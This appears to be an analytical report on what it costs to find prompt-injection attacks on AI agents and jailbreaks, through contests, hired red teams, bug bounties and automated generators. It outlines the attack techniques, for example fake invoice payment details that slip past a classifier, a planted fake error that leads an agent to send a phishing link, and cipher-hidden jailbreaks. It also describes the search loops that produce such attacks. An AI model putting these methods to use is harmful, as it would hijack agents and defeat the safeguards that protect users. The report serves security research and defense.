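Gray Swan has continued to hold IPI Arena rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Beam is a model from the AI company Reflection, which helped pay for the largest contest so far.

That contest, IPI Black, opened on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. Its other sponsors were Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week through November 2. On November 3, its *Latest News* page still listed no results.

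IPI Black is closer to real use than the late-2025 contest, for which the organizers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Abdulhamid and colleagues say that IPI Black contestants attack production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools in a finished product. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that all models on the public Arena have their safeguards on. An attack that works in IPI Black is therefore better evidence that a criminal could use it against a customer.

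Each success in IPI Black will probably cost more than one in the IPI Arena. If IPI Black also produced 8,648 successes, the prize money would be about $35 per success. Matching the IPI Arena's $4.63 would take about 65,000 successes against better-defended targets. The higher price wouldn't necessarily make the contest a worse deal, because the sponsors would be paying for weaknesses in products that people use.

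### Hired red teams

Companies can't put some models in a public contest, such as unreleased ones or ones without their usual safeguards. For these, Gray Swan runs private arenas, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. A company that hires testers can also tell them what to attack, whereas the IPI Arena's contestants chose their own models and scenarios.

Reflection hired testers for 1,000 hours from Handshake and 500 from Mercor, two companies that supply experts for AI work. Abdulhamid and colleagues report the hours but not the price. The testers covered 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, for an average of about 115 hours each. They tried to get harmful answers from the model, not to hijack an agent with planted text. Reflection used the failures they found in early rounds to train the model before later rounds.

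The cost depends on the hourly rate, which has to be assumed. The 1,500 hours would cost $75,000 at $50 an hour, or $300,000 at $200 an hour. The higher figure is as much as the whole IPI Black prize pool. Neither figure includes any fees the suppliers charge separately, or the time Reflection staff spent managing the work and reviewing the results.

A tester paid $100 an hour would have to find a working attack every three minutes to match the IPI Arena's prize money per success, or about every half hour to match the $51 in the illustration above.

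In internal testing, Reflection's staff made more than 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, with software helping in some categories. That gives some idea of a realistic pace. If hired testers matched it and succeeded as often as the IPI Arena's contestants did on average, they would find two working attacks every three hours. At $100 an hour, each would cost about $150. At the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, each would cost about $960.

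These estimates are rough. Reflection's attempts aimed at harmful answers, and writing a convincing injection for an agent may take longer. The 96 hours might also be the length of the exercise rather than the total working time, in which case a team of several people would have been slower per person. But a company would presumably hire people who are better than the average contestant.

### The supply of skilled people

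Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. When the Arena opened in 2024, a clever contestant could usually get even the best-defended chatbots to break their rules within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than attacking a chatbot, because the attacker has to set up a test environment and place the attack text where the agent will read it.

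The size of the Arena's community is a poor measure of how many people do the work. Kahn reports about 15,000 members on its Discord channel, and Gray Swan's marketing page *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people. But only 464 took part in the IPI Arena contest, and about 50 of them did most of the work. Fredrikson told Kahn that the community would definitely be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested.

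Turnout fell from almost 2,000 people in the spring 2025 contest to 464 in the IPI Arena, but that may not support him. The prize pool fell by about the same proportion, leaving prize money at about $86 per participant both times, so turnout may simply depend on the size of the pool. At that rate, IPI Black's pool would attract about 3,500 contestants. A much lower turnout would be better evidence of a shortage than anything in the earlier contests, although harder scenarios could also put off people who have the skills.

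Contestants can also use those skills in other contests. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, which ran in November and December 2025, offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for attacks on software-engineering agents and required conventional hacking skills. In September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike held a $100,000 contest.

Some contestants also want a job. In the spring 2025 contest, the top ten won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. By June, Gray Swan (2025) said it had hired more than ten contractors from the Arena's participants and paid over $370,000 in prizes across all its contests. The hope of paid work helps explain why people make thousands of attempts for a small chance of a prize. Contests can also lose their best unpaid attackers to jobs where every hour must be paid for.

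The shortage may not be permanent. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the redesigned Arena has beginner challenges and training certificates. His company benefits if more people join, so he has a reason to be encouraging. Even if he's right, it isn't clear that training would produce many people who can invent a template like Holodeck rather than use one.

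## What bug bounties pay for attacks on AI agents

A company with a bug bounty publishes what it will pay outside researchers for the attacks they submit. Several large AI companies now offer rewards for hijacking an agent. These are well below the six-figure rewards that make the news, which are mostly for flaws in ordinary software.

### From report to payment

A bounty program starts with a scope, which lists the products and weaknesses the company will pay for. For instance, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, in browsers, phone apps, Windows and two messaging services. A researcher tests Copilot from a personal account, then sends Microsoft a description of the attack and the ID of the conversation where it worked.

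Staff then try to reproduce the attack. This is harder with agents than with most software, because an agent may follow planted instructions on one run and not on the next. OpenAI (2026) pays for an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. Suppose staff run each reported attack ten times and accept those that succeed at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass this test 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail it 17% of the time. If staff instead ran each attack 100 times and required 50 successes, the weaker attack would pass less than 3% of the time, but checking each report would take ten times as many runs.

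Microsoft sets the reward by the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. For a critical flaw of the type it calls inference manipulation, it pays $8,000 with a high-quality report, which saves its staff work, and $2,000 with a low-quality one.

Staff also check whether the attack is new. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for weaknesses that are already public, or for attack patterns if it is investigating broad mitigations for them. The second exclusion could rule out many attacks on agents. For example, if Microsoft is investigating a general defense against instructions hidden in web pages, it can decline to pay for a new attack of that kind even if the attack works.

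### Who pays for failed searches

A company that pays only for valid new reports leaves the risk of failure to the researchers. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 20 hours trying to hijack an agent, and their time is worth $50 an hour. Ten succeed, but four of them report attacks that others have already reported, so the company pays six rewards of $5,000. The researchers earn $30,000 for $100,000 worth of time. If the company had hired them at $50 an hour, it would have paid the full $100,000.

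Skilled researchers can still earn good money. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025 across all its programs, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That averages about $24,000 each, not counting those who searched and found nothing.

The company doesn't pay for failed searches, but it still has to pay to check every report, including bad ones that take little effort to send. If checking a report costs t, a share v of reports is both valid and new, and the reward is R, then each paid finding costs the company R + t/v. With a $5,000 reward and $200 per check, a finding costs $5,400 if half the reports are valid and new, and $15,000 if only 2% are.

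### Rewards for hijacking agents

The following table compares three programs that cover attacks on agents:

| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Microsoft Copilot Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as of | March 2026 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| What counts | Outside text that makes a user's agent act harmfully or leak data | Harmful actions, data theft and other abuse through an AI product | Security flaws in consumer Copilot |
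| Reproduction | At least 50% of the time | Researcher must verify the report | Must work on the latest version |
| Maximum | $7,500 | $20,000 for harmful actions, before any bonuses | $30,000, but probably $8,000 for most injections |

OpenAI's program covers products such as its Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. To earn the maximum reward of $7,500, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend ways to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Reward amounts are at OpenAI's discretion. The program excludes jailbreaks, as well as other ways around OpenAI's content policy that cause no demonstrable harm.

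The Safety program is for problems that don't qualify as conventional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI also has a Security program with much higher rewards, and OpenAI staff can move reports between the two. An attack that only gets the agent to misuse access it already has would probably stay in the Safety program. If it also gave the attacker access beyond what OpenAI had authorized, it would belong in the Security program and could earn many times more.

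Google's top rewards are $20,000 for harmful actions and $15,000 for data theft, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* puts the maximum at $30,000, presumably because it includes bonuses. Researchers have to demonstrate a clear threat, so an injection that only makes the model say something odd wouldn't qualify. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two attacks that would qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarizes all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

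Microsoft's bounty price list has no separate entry for prompt injection. The closest category seems to be inference manipulation, which pays up to $8,000. But an injection that leaks data might count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000, and one that runs code might count as code injection, which pays up to $30,000. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for getting Copilot to reveal its system prompt.

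Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, runs in Outlook, Word and Teams, where a successful injection could expose a company's email and documents. Microsoft opened its bounty for this product only to participants in a live hacking event, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. The bounty excluded agents that customers had designed insecurely, so a company that builds its own agent can't count on it to find flaws in the agent's design.

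### What companies have paid

Typical payments are far below the maximum. A few days after the Safety program opened, OpenAI had paid two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The Security program had paid for 417 bugs in total. Its payments averaged $590.95 over the previous three months, and its maximum was $100,000.

An average of $500 is about 100 times the prize money per successful attack in the IPI Arena. The comparison is rough because the Arena also paid for near-copies of old attacks on models without their usual filters, while OpenAI pays for new attacks on finished products. The two rewards may not have been for hijacking agents, since the Safety program also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans.

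Google's invitation-only hacking events give a larger sample:

| Event in 2025 | Reports | Rewards | Rewards per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, AI only | over 70 | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, cloud services | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, including AI, Android and cloud | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

These averages cover all reports filed, so the reports Google accepted may have averaged more. The AI reports earned about as much as those in Las Vegas and Mexico City, but less than half as much as the cloud reports.

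SecurityWeek reports that Google paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products between 2023, when it extended its bounties to them, and October 2025. If that total includes the Tokyo event, a small group of invited researchers earned almost all of it, and the open program paid out very little in two years. Google's rewards may have been too low to attract much effort. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new program, set a maximum of $13,337.

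### Rewards for jailbreaks and software flaws

Some of the largest AI bounties are for jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. That price doesn't indicate what Anthropic would pay for hijacking an agent.

In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five dangerous biology questions without triggering moderation (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent, though still private. The reward is now over six times the Safety program's maximum for hijacking an agent. The jailbreak has to work on every question, and it could enable much greater harm than the theft of one user's email.

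The top rewards for ordinary software flaws are higher still. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it would raise the top reward in its Security program from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw usually earns less, with a base reward of up to $30,000 in core products such as ChatGPT.

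### What an unclaimed reward shows

If a company offers $50,000 for an attack and nobody claims the reward, the company might conclude that such an attack costs more than $50,000 to find, because anyone who could find one for less would profit. The company could measure the cost by raising the reward until someone claimed it.

But researchers compare their costs with the payment they expect, which is less than the advertised maximum because someone else may report the attack first or the company may rate it as low severity. If a working attack has a 50% chance of earning anything, and the usual payment is $2,000, it is worth $1,000 on average to the person who finds it. If nobody claimed a $7,500 maximum, that would then show only that the attack costs more than about $1,000 to find. The same applies to OpenAI's spring biology bounty, which promised $25,000 only to the first winner. A researcher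 with a one-in-five chance of finishing first would value a successful jailbreak at $5,000, plus the expected value of any smaller award.

The argument also depends on enough skilled people looking for attacks. Only about 50 people did most of the work in the IPI Arena, and private bounties exclude many people who might try. Those with the right skills may prefer to look for ordinary software flaws, which can earn them much more. A reward may therefore go unclaimed simply because researchers had better uses for their time.

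Researchers also need to trust the company to pay. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to decide what a report is worth, which makes a long search riskier. A researcher who finds an attack could instead take it to another buyer, such as a contest like IPI Black or a criminal who offers more than the bounty.

Even if all these conditions hold, the rules may exclude the cheapest attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time doesn't meet OpenAI's 50% requirement, but a criminal who emails it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail could hijack about 100 agents. Microsoft may pay nothing for an attack based on a known but unfixed pattern, though the attack could still work on its users. An unclaimed reward is therefore no evidence of what it costs to find attacks that the company wouldn't have paid for.

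The evidence also goes out of date, because each new version of an agent may close old weaknesses or open new ones, and better attack software lowers the cost of searching. An unclaimed reward is therefore weak evidence about what an attack would cost several months later.

An unclaimed reward is stronger evidence that attacks are hard to find if the reward is large, open to everyone, available for a long time and covers unreliable attacks. OpenAI's agent bounty is open to the public, but its rewards are small and it excludes unreliable attacks. Researchers also began collecting rewards from the Safety program within days. A paid claim is often more informative than an unclaimed reward, because it shows that at least one person found a valid problem and thought the likely payment was worth the effort of reporting it.

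### AI-written reports

Language models make it cheaper both to find real flaws and to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. The evidence on how this affects bounties comes from ordinary software.

In March 2026 Google warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports, including some about imaginary bugs and others about trivial ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). By early October it had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google said that many of the automated reports were invalid, but "many" is too vague to use in estimating the cost of triage.

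The global Internet Bug Bounty temporarily stopped taking reports, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). In July, GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

Google also changed its prices in spring 2026, raising the top Android reward to $1.5 million. ThaiCERT describes this as a way to steer researchers toward complex flaws that still require human expertise, but AI is already starting to do some of that work. In October, Google paid a record $250,000 to the security company XBOW, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). XBOW's researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on the Chrome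 browser in six days. The reward comes to about $42,000 a day, before subtracting salaries, computing and the cost of any projects that failed.

OpenAI responded differently in November 2026. On average, it more than quadrupled the midpoints of its Security rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, and it added bonuses for high-quality reports and for loyal researchers. Pogorelec writes that OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, because it helps engineers develop a fix. Requiring a proof of concept also screens out false reports better than judging how well a report is written, since a language model can fluently describe a bug that doesn't exist but can't make it work.

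Private schemes and loyalty bonuses favor researchers with a good record, which should mean fewer bad reports. They may also discourage talented newcomers, such as the Melbourne lawyer who once led the Gray Swan Arena.

Bounties for agent attacks could face a different problem, because an attack generator can produce thousands of injections that work, many of them variations on one idea. Imaginary attacks are easy to reject, since software can replay a reported injection and check whether the agent takes the harmful action. At $0.05 per run, the price assumed for the IPI Arena above, 20 runs would cost $1. But if someone submitted 1,000 working variations on one idea, and deciding whether each was new took $20 of staff time, the company would spend $20,000 on triage and owe a single reward of $7,500 at OpenAI's maximum.

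## Automated attack search without training

An ordinary language model can write attacks on agents without special training, as long as other software runs each attack and reports the result. The fixed cost is then small, so the total cost depends mostly on the price of each attempt and how many attempts the target withstands.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The generator proposes attacks. The software then runs the target with each one and scores the result, selects the most promising attacks, and updates what the generator will see in the next round. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

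Suppose an attack generator is used to make an email agent forward an invoice to a stranger. The first attack is a direct order, and the agent responds that the text looks suspicious. The generator uses that response to rewrite the order as a routine note about where invoices go. Each round requires at least one call to the generator and one full run of the agent, and often a call to a judge.

On a hard target, nearly every early attack fails, so a success check that returns only yes or no gives the generator little information. Search methods differ mainly in what other feedback they give the generator and in what they carry over from one scenario to the next.

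### Evolutionary search

The search that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 works like selective breeding. A controller program stores earlier attacks in a grid, sorted by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps only the best attack in each cell. This stops near-copies of one good attack from taking over. Each round has four steps:

1. The controller picks some earlier attacks, both high-scoring and random ones.
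2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads them, along with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new versions.
3. The target runs with each new version in place.
4. A critic model scores each result from 1 to 10, and the controller files the new attacks in the grid.

Nasr and colleagues allowed an automated search up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, the search succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini, another 2025 model, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 attempts among the successes.

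The medians leave out the failures, which use the most attempts. If the 60 scenarios that broke on GPT-5 Mini took about 58 attempts each and the other 20 used all 800, the campaign took about 19,500 attempts, or 325 per broken scenario. That is 25 times the figure for Gemini, although the medians differ by a factor of less than five. Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts. Stopping at 200 would lower the GPT-5 Mini figure to about 125 attempts per broken scenario, but would miss any that would have broken later.

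### PIMiner's strategy library

The evolutionary search starts over on every scenario. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a generator that records what it learns and reuses it. Its strategy library is a folder of text files. Each file describes one way to build an attack, with examples, the models and tasks it suits, and when it fails.

PIMiner fills the library by attacking batches of practice scenarios:

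1. A router model compares the scenario with a summary of each strategy and picks the three most suitable.
2. An attacker model writes an injection, studies the target's response, explains why the attack failed and tries again, up to ten times. It also sees notes on scenarios already finished in the same batch.
3. After the batch, a digester model sorts the successes by how they worked. It adds them as examples to existing files or starts a new file, and it records what the failures show about each strategy's limits.

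Wang and colleagues ran eight batches of 20 scenarios to build a library of seven strategies. They then froze the library and used it on new scenarios and targets. Building the library changes no model's weights, but it is still a fixed cost.

They report spending roughly $20, all of it on fees for running the targets, because a Claude Code subscription covered the other models. They estimate that at list prices the attacker would have cost about $115, the router $7 and the digester $5, for a total of about $147 including the target fees. The eight batches allowed at most 1,600 attempts, so at those prices the attacker and the target together cost at least 8 cents per attempt, of which the target accounts for little more than 1 cent.

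The library seems to help models other than the one that wrote it. Wang and colleagues added it to PAIR, an older search method that normally revises each attack without such notes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini on the IPI Arena rose from 14% to 52%. A company could therefore build the library with an expensive model and run the attacks with a cheap one.

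The number of attempts needed still depends on the target. PIMiner made up to ten attempts at each of 21 IPI Arena scenarios it had not previously attacked. Against GPT-4o-mini, an older model, it broke 17. That is at most about 12 attempts per broken scenario, including attempts on the scenarios it failed to break. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it broke one, with more than 200 attempts across all 21 scenarios.

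### AutoDojo's leaderboard

PIMiner writes each attack for a known user request, but a real attacker often plants one text without knowing what the user will ask. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each attack on every user task that leads the agent to read the planted text, and scores it by the number of tasks on which the agent obeys the planted text.

AutoDojo keeps a leaderboard of attacks, starting with some from earlier methods. In each round, a language model reads the top five, guesses what kind of defense is in use, and writes one new attack. Ma and colleagues allow only six rounds, so each scenario takes roughly six agent runs plus those needed to score the starting attacks.

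Even this short search can get around a filter. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack contains an obvious instruction to send money elsewhere, which PIGuard removes. AutoDojo's version looks like an ordinary invoice with new payment details, so PIGuard doesn't remove it and the agent pays the attacker.

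When Ma and colleagues also gave the generator PIGuard's scores as feedback, the success rate fell to 23.4%, largely because the generator prioritized getting past the filter and wrote attacks too mild to influence the agent.

With no defense in place, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58.6% for the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues required the final attack to be new, so the search could not reuse an old one that worked better, as a real attacker could. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, a more resistant 2025 model, AutoDojo succeeded 1.8% of the time.

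### AutoPI's sweep through a list of techniques

AutoPI, the generator that Damianakis and Psounis built, starts from a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 variants. It handles each scenario in three phases:

1. It tries AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack.
2. It goes through the list. For each variant, the generator reads a definition and usually an example, then writes one short line that applies it to the scenario.
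3. It returns to the lines that failed and rewrites each up to three times. A judge model reads the record of the failed run and gives a one-sentence diagnosis, which the generator uses for the next rewrite.

AutoPI makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts and stops at the first success. In one scenario, the user wants a summary of a web article sent to a colleague, and the attacker wants the colleague to receive a phishing link. The seventh attempt worked, using a fake error message planted in the article that gave sending the link as the fallback.

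Damianakis and Psounis also tested a seed strategy, which skips the list and rewrites the fixed attack up to 600 times. This strategy needs a good attack to start from. AgentDojo's developers had written one for their own scenarios, but it broke none of the 41 in the IPI Arena. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting it broke 12 and the full sweep broke 14. Anyone using the seed strategy on a new kind of agent may first have to pay a person to write a better seed.

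### Comparison at equal compute

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner, AutoDojo and Climbing the Hill, whose attack model had already been trained with reinforcement learning. They attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model they ran on their own machines. AutoPI's full sweep generated 147 million tokens, which they convert to about 51 GPU-hours, and they used that total to set the budget for the other methods.

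The dollar column below uses an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour. At $4, every figure in it would double.

| Generator | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Compute per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | at least $0.13 |
| AutoPI, seed strategy | 0.6 | up to 601 | 68.2% | $0.12 |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | $0.19 |
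| AutoPI, full sweep | 0.6 | up to 529 | 42.9% | $0.25 |
| AutoDojo | 2.9 | about 100 | 62.2%, without Workspace | $0.31 |

A PIMiner attempt costs 24 times as much as an AutoPI attempt, mainly because PIMiner's attacker model generates about ten thousand tokens each time. Yet PIMiner cost less per broken scenario than AutoPI's full sweep because it needed far fewer attempts. The full sweep also has a different purpose, to find many kinds of attack.

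AutoDojo's result is not directly comparable with AutoPI's, because AutoDojo skipped the difficult Workspace suite and used about three times its share of the budget. Without Workspace, AutoPI's seed strategy broke 86.9% of scenarios and the full sweep broke 73.6%.

PIMiner had an advantage because Damianakis and Psounis built its library on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B itself as the practice target. Climbing the Hill benefited from how they counted its training. They estimate that the training took at least 78 GPU-hours, but they spread this over all 99,000 attempts they made with the method against Qwen, including many outside the equal-compute comparison. If they had counted all the training in this comparison, Climbing the Hill would have exceeded the budget before its first attempt, and each broken scenario would have cost about $0.24 instead of $0.13.

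The dollar figures also assume that the GPUs are always busy. In practice, the full sweep occupied GPUs for about 96 hours, not 51, and the seed strategy for about 145. If a company rented GPUs for that long at the same price, each strategy would cost about 45 to 47 cents per broken scenario, and the seed strategy's advantage would nearly disappear.

### The effect of a robust target

Damianakis and Psounis ran the same generators against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust commercial model, on a sample of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI's results show how differently the two targets respond to more attempts:

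| Attempts per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the fixed attack) | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Up to 133 (the list, without rewrites) | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Up to 529 (the full sweep) | 42.9% | 6.2% |

On Haiku, the full sweep broke six scenarios, and the fixed attack had already broken four of them on the first attempt. The other 91 scenarios could have taken up to 91 × 529 = 48,139 attempts, but the whole run took about 44,500, presumably because the generator sometimes failed to produce a usable line.

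The rewriting phase shows most clearly how the number of attempts needed to break a scenario changes between models. On Qwen, it added about 214,000 attempts and broke roughly 175 more scenarios, or one for every 1,200 attempts. On Haiku, it added about 33,000 attempts and broke one more scenario. A single scenario is too little evidence for a precise rate, but Haiku clearly took many more attempts per broken scenario.

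The generators also perform almost equally well against Haiku. Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each broke five of the 97 scenarios. AutoPI broke only one or two more scenarios than the other generators, which Damianakis and Psounis describe as a 20% to 50% higher success rate, and it made several times as many attempts.

Haiku is a hosted model, so each attempt also has a fee, which is about the same whichever generator wrote the attack. The next table uses $0.05 per agent run, as in the IPI Arena example above, and $2 per GPU-hour for the generator. It leaves out the cost of training and library building.

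| Generator | Agent runs | Generator's GPU-hours | Scenarios broken | Cost per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 97 | 0 | 4 | $1.21 |
| Climbing the Hill | 9,700 | 1.5 | 5 | $98 |
| PIMiner | 6,100 | 105 | 5 | $103 |
| AutoPI, list without rewrites | 11,400 | 4 | 5 | $116 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 44,500 | 12 | 6 | $375 |

The full sweep's own computing cost about $24 and the agent runs cost $2,225, so making the generator cheaper would barely change the total. The two scenarios that the fixed attack had missed cost over $1,100 each.

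A price per attempt is therefore almost meaningless without a success rate on a particular target. AutoPI's attempts are the cheapest in the comparison, but it used far more of them on Haiku. PIMiner's slow, expensive attempts make more sense when each agent run costs money, provided the company can wait. PIMiner's run against Haiku took 53 hours, compared with about six for AutoPI's full sweep.

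### AutoRISE's search for attack programs

In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates attacks. Other software runs the program for five minutes and scores the results, and the coding agent keeps the edit if the score improves. The score depends mostly on the attacks' success rate but also rewards variety. The targets are chat models, which give one reply per attempt, and the attacks are jailbreaks, so the costs don't carry over to attacks on agents.

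The two main runs cost $115.85 in total:

| Targets | Cost | Successful jailbreaks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four less resistant models, including GPT-4.1 | $41.07 | 579 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 and o4-mini | $74.78 | 258 | $0.29 |

These are fees for model calls. If the coding agent ran on a subscription, as PIMiner's attacker did, its cost would come on top.

Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the program's original techniques stalled at success rates of 1% to 2%. The coding agent then invented two new techniques, which produced 97% of the successes. One hides the request in a cipher, and the other buries it under many harmless questions and answers. Successes came slowly at first and sped up later, so a company that stopped early because they looked too expensive might have missed both techniques.

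The coding agent seems to do better when it is free to rewrite the program. In a separate test on GPT-4.1, its success rate in the later rounds reached 79% when it could change anything, 64% when it could add only new templates and settings, and 46% when it could change only numbers.

Gautam and colleagues saved 200 prompts from each run and put the cost of testing them on another model at $1 to $3. This covers sending the prompts and judging the replies, but not a new search. The prompts developed on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini succeeded 44.5% of the time on Grok 4 and 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2. At $3 per model, each success would cost about 3 cents on Grok 4 and 18 cents on GPT-5.2.

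When Gautam and colleagues re-sent the successful prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and about 43% on o4-mini. Counting only repeatable jailbreaks raises the cost per jailbreak from $0.29 to between about $0.67 and $1.

### Hidden costs

Judging can cost more than attacking. AutoRISE uses three models to judge every reply, and they accounted for 54% to 72% of its spending. AgentDojo checks results with a program, which costs almost nothing, but a search there may still use a paid model to explain failures, as the evolutionary search and AutoPI do.

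Judges also make mistakes. Gautam and colleagues tested their first judging instructions on replies that people had already labeled, and only 66.5% of the replies the judge marked as harmful were harmful. New instructions raised that share to 91.3%. At 66.5%, a reported price of $0.29 per success would really be about $0.44.

False successes matter most on a robust target, where real ones are rare. On the two larger sets of labeled replies, judges using the improved instructions wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a target that only 1% of attacks break, about four in five recorded successes would be false. The judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are easier to recognize than the borderline replies in such datasets. But a search keeps whatever scores well, so it can also end up producing the replies that the judges get wrong.

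Some generators refuse to write attacks. On the IPI Arena, AutoPI's generator returned no usable line in 24% of the full sweep's attempts because it declined some of the goals, even though it was an open model running locally without a provider's filters. A scenario that stayed unbroken therefore got 378 agent runs on average instead of 529. Refusals save the cost of the skipped runs, but they leave techniques untested, so the target can look more robust than it is.

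The test environment also adds to the compute each attempt takes. AutoPI used about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt on AgentDojo but 1.8 on the IPI Arena, where a language model has to simulate the tools as well as judge the reply.

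## Attack models trained by reinforcement learning

AutoPI and PIMiner use ordinary language models, and PIMiner keeps what it learns in text files. Reinforcement learning changes the attack model itself, making it more likely to write the kinds of attack that have worked before. Training adds a fixed and sometimes very large cost, but the owner can then reuse the trained model on new scenarios and sometimes on new targets.

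### How an attack model learns

The attack model writes a group of attacks for one scenario, and the target runs with each one in place. An attack earns a reward of 1 if the target carries out the harmful goal and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm adjusts the attack model's parameters so that attacks with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attack as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attack in a group of 15 succeeds, it scores about +3.7 and each failure scores about −0.27. If all 15 fail, they all score zero, and the attack model has no success to learn from, although the 15 runs of the target still cost money.

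A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of K attacks is useful as 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K, where s is the probability that each attack succeeds. For groups of 15, that is 79% when s is 10% and 1.5% when s is 0.1%. Getting one useful group therefore takes about 19 target runs on average at the higher success rate and about 1,000 at the lower one.

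### RL-Hammer and PISmith

Because attacks on a defended target rarely succeed, RL-Hammer trains its attack model on two targets at once, the one being tested and an undefended one. The attack model succeeds often against the undefended target, but adding it doubles the number of target runs, and what the model learns from those successes may be of little use against the harder target.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack model against a single target and changed the reinforcement learning algorithm in two ways. When few attacks succeed, PISmith rewards the attack model for varying its wording and gives each success up to five times the usual weight. Both effects fade as successes become common.

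PISmith was tested on an open model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. On average, 5% of attempts succeeded with ordinary GRPO, 48% with RL-Hammer and 87% with PISmith. Without the reward for variety, PISmith's success rate fell to 9%, and without the extra weight on successes it fell to 57%.

The paper also counts queries to the target. The next table compares the two trained attackers with PAIR, which rewrites attacks for each case without training:

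| Method | Training queries | Attack queries | Cases broken, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 16% |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 70% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | almost 100% |

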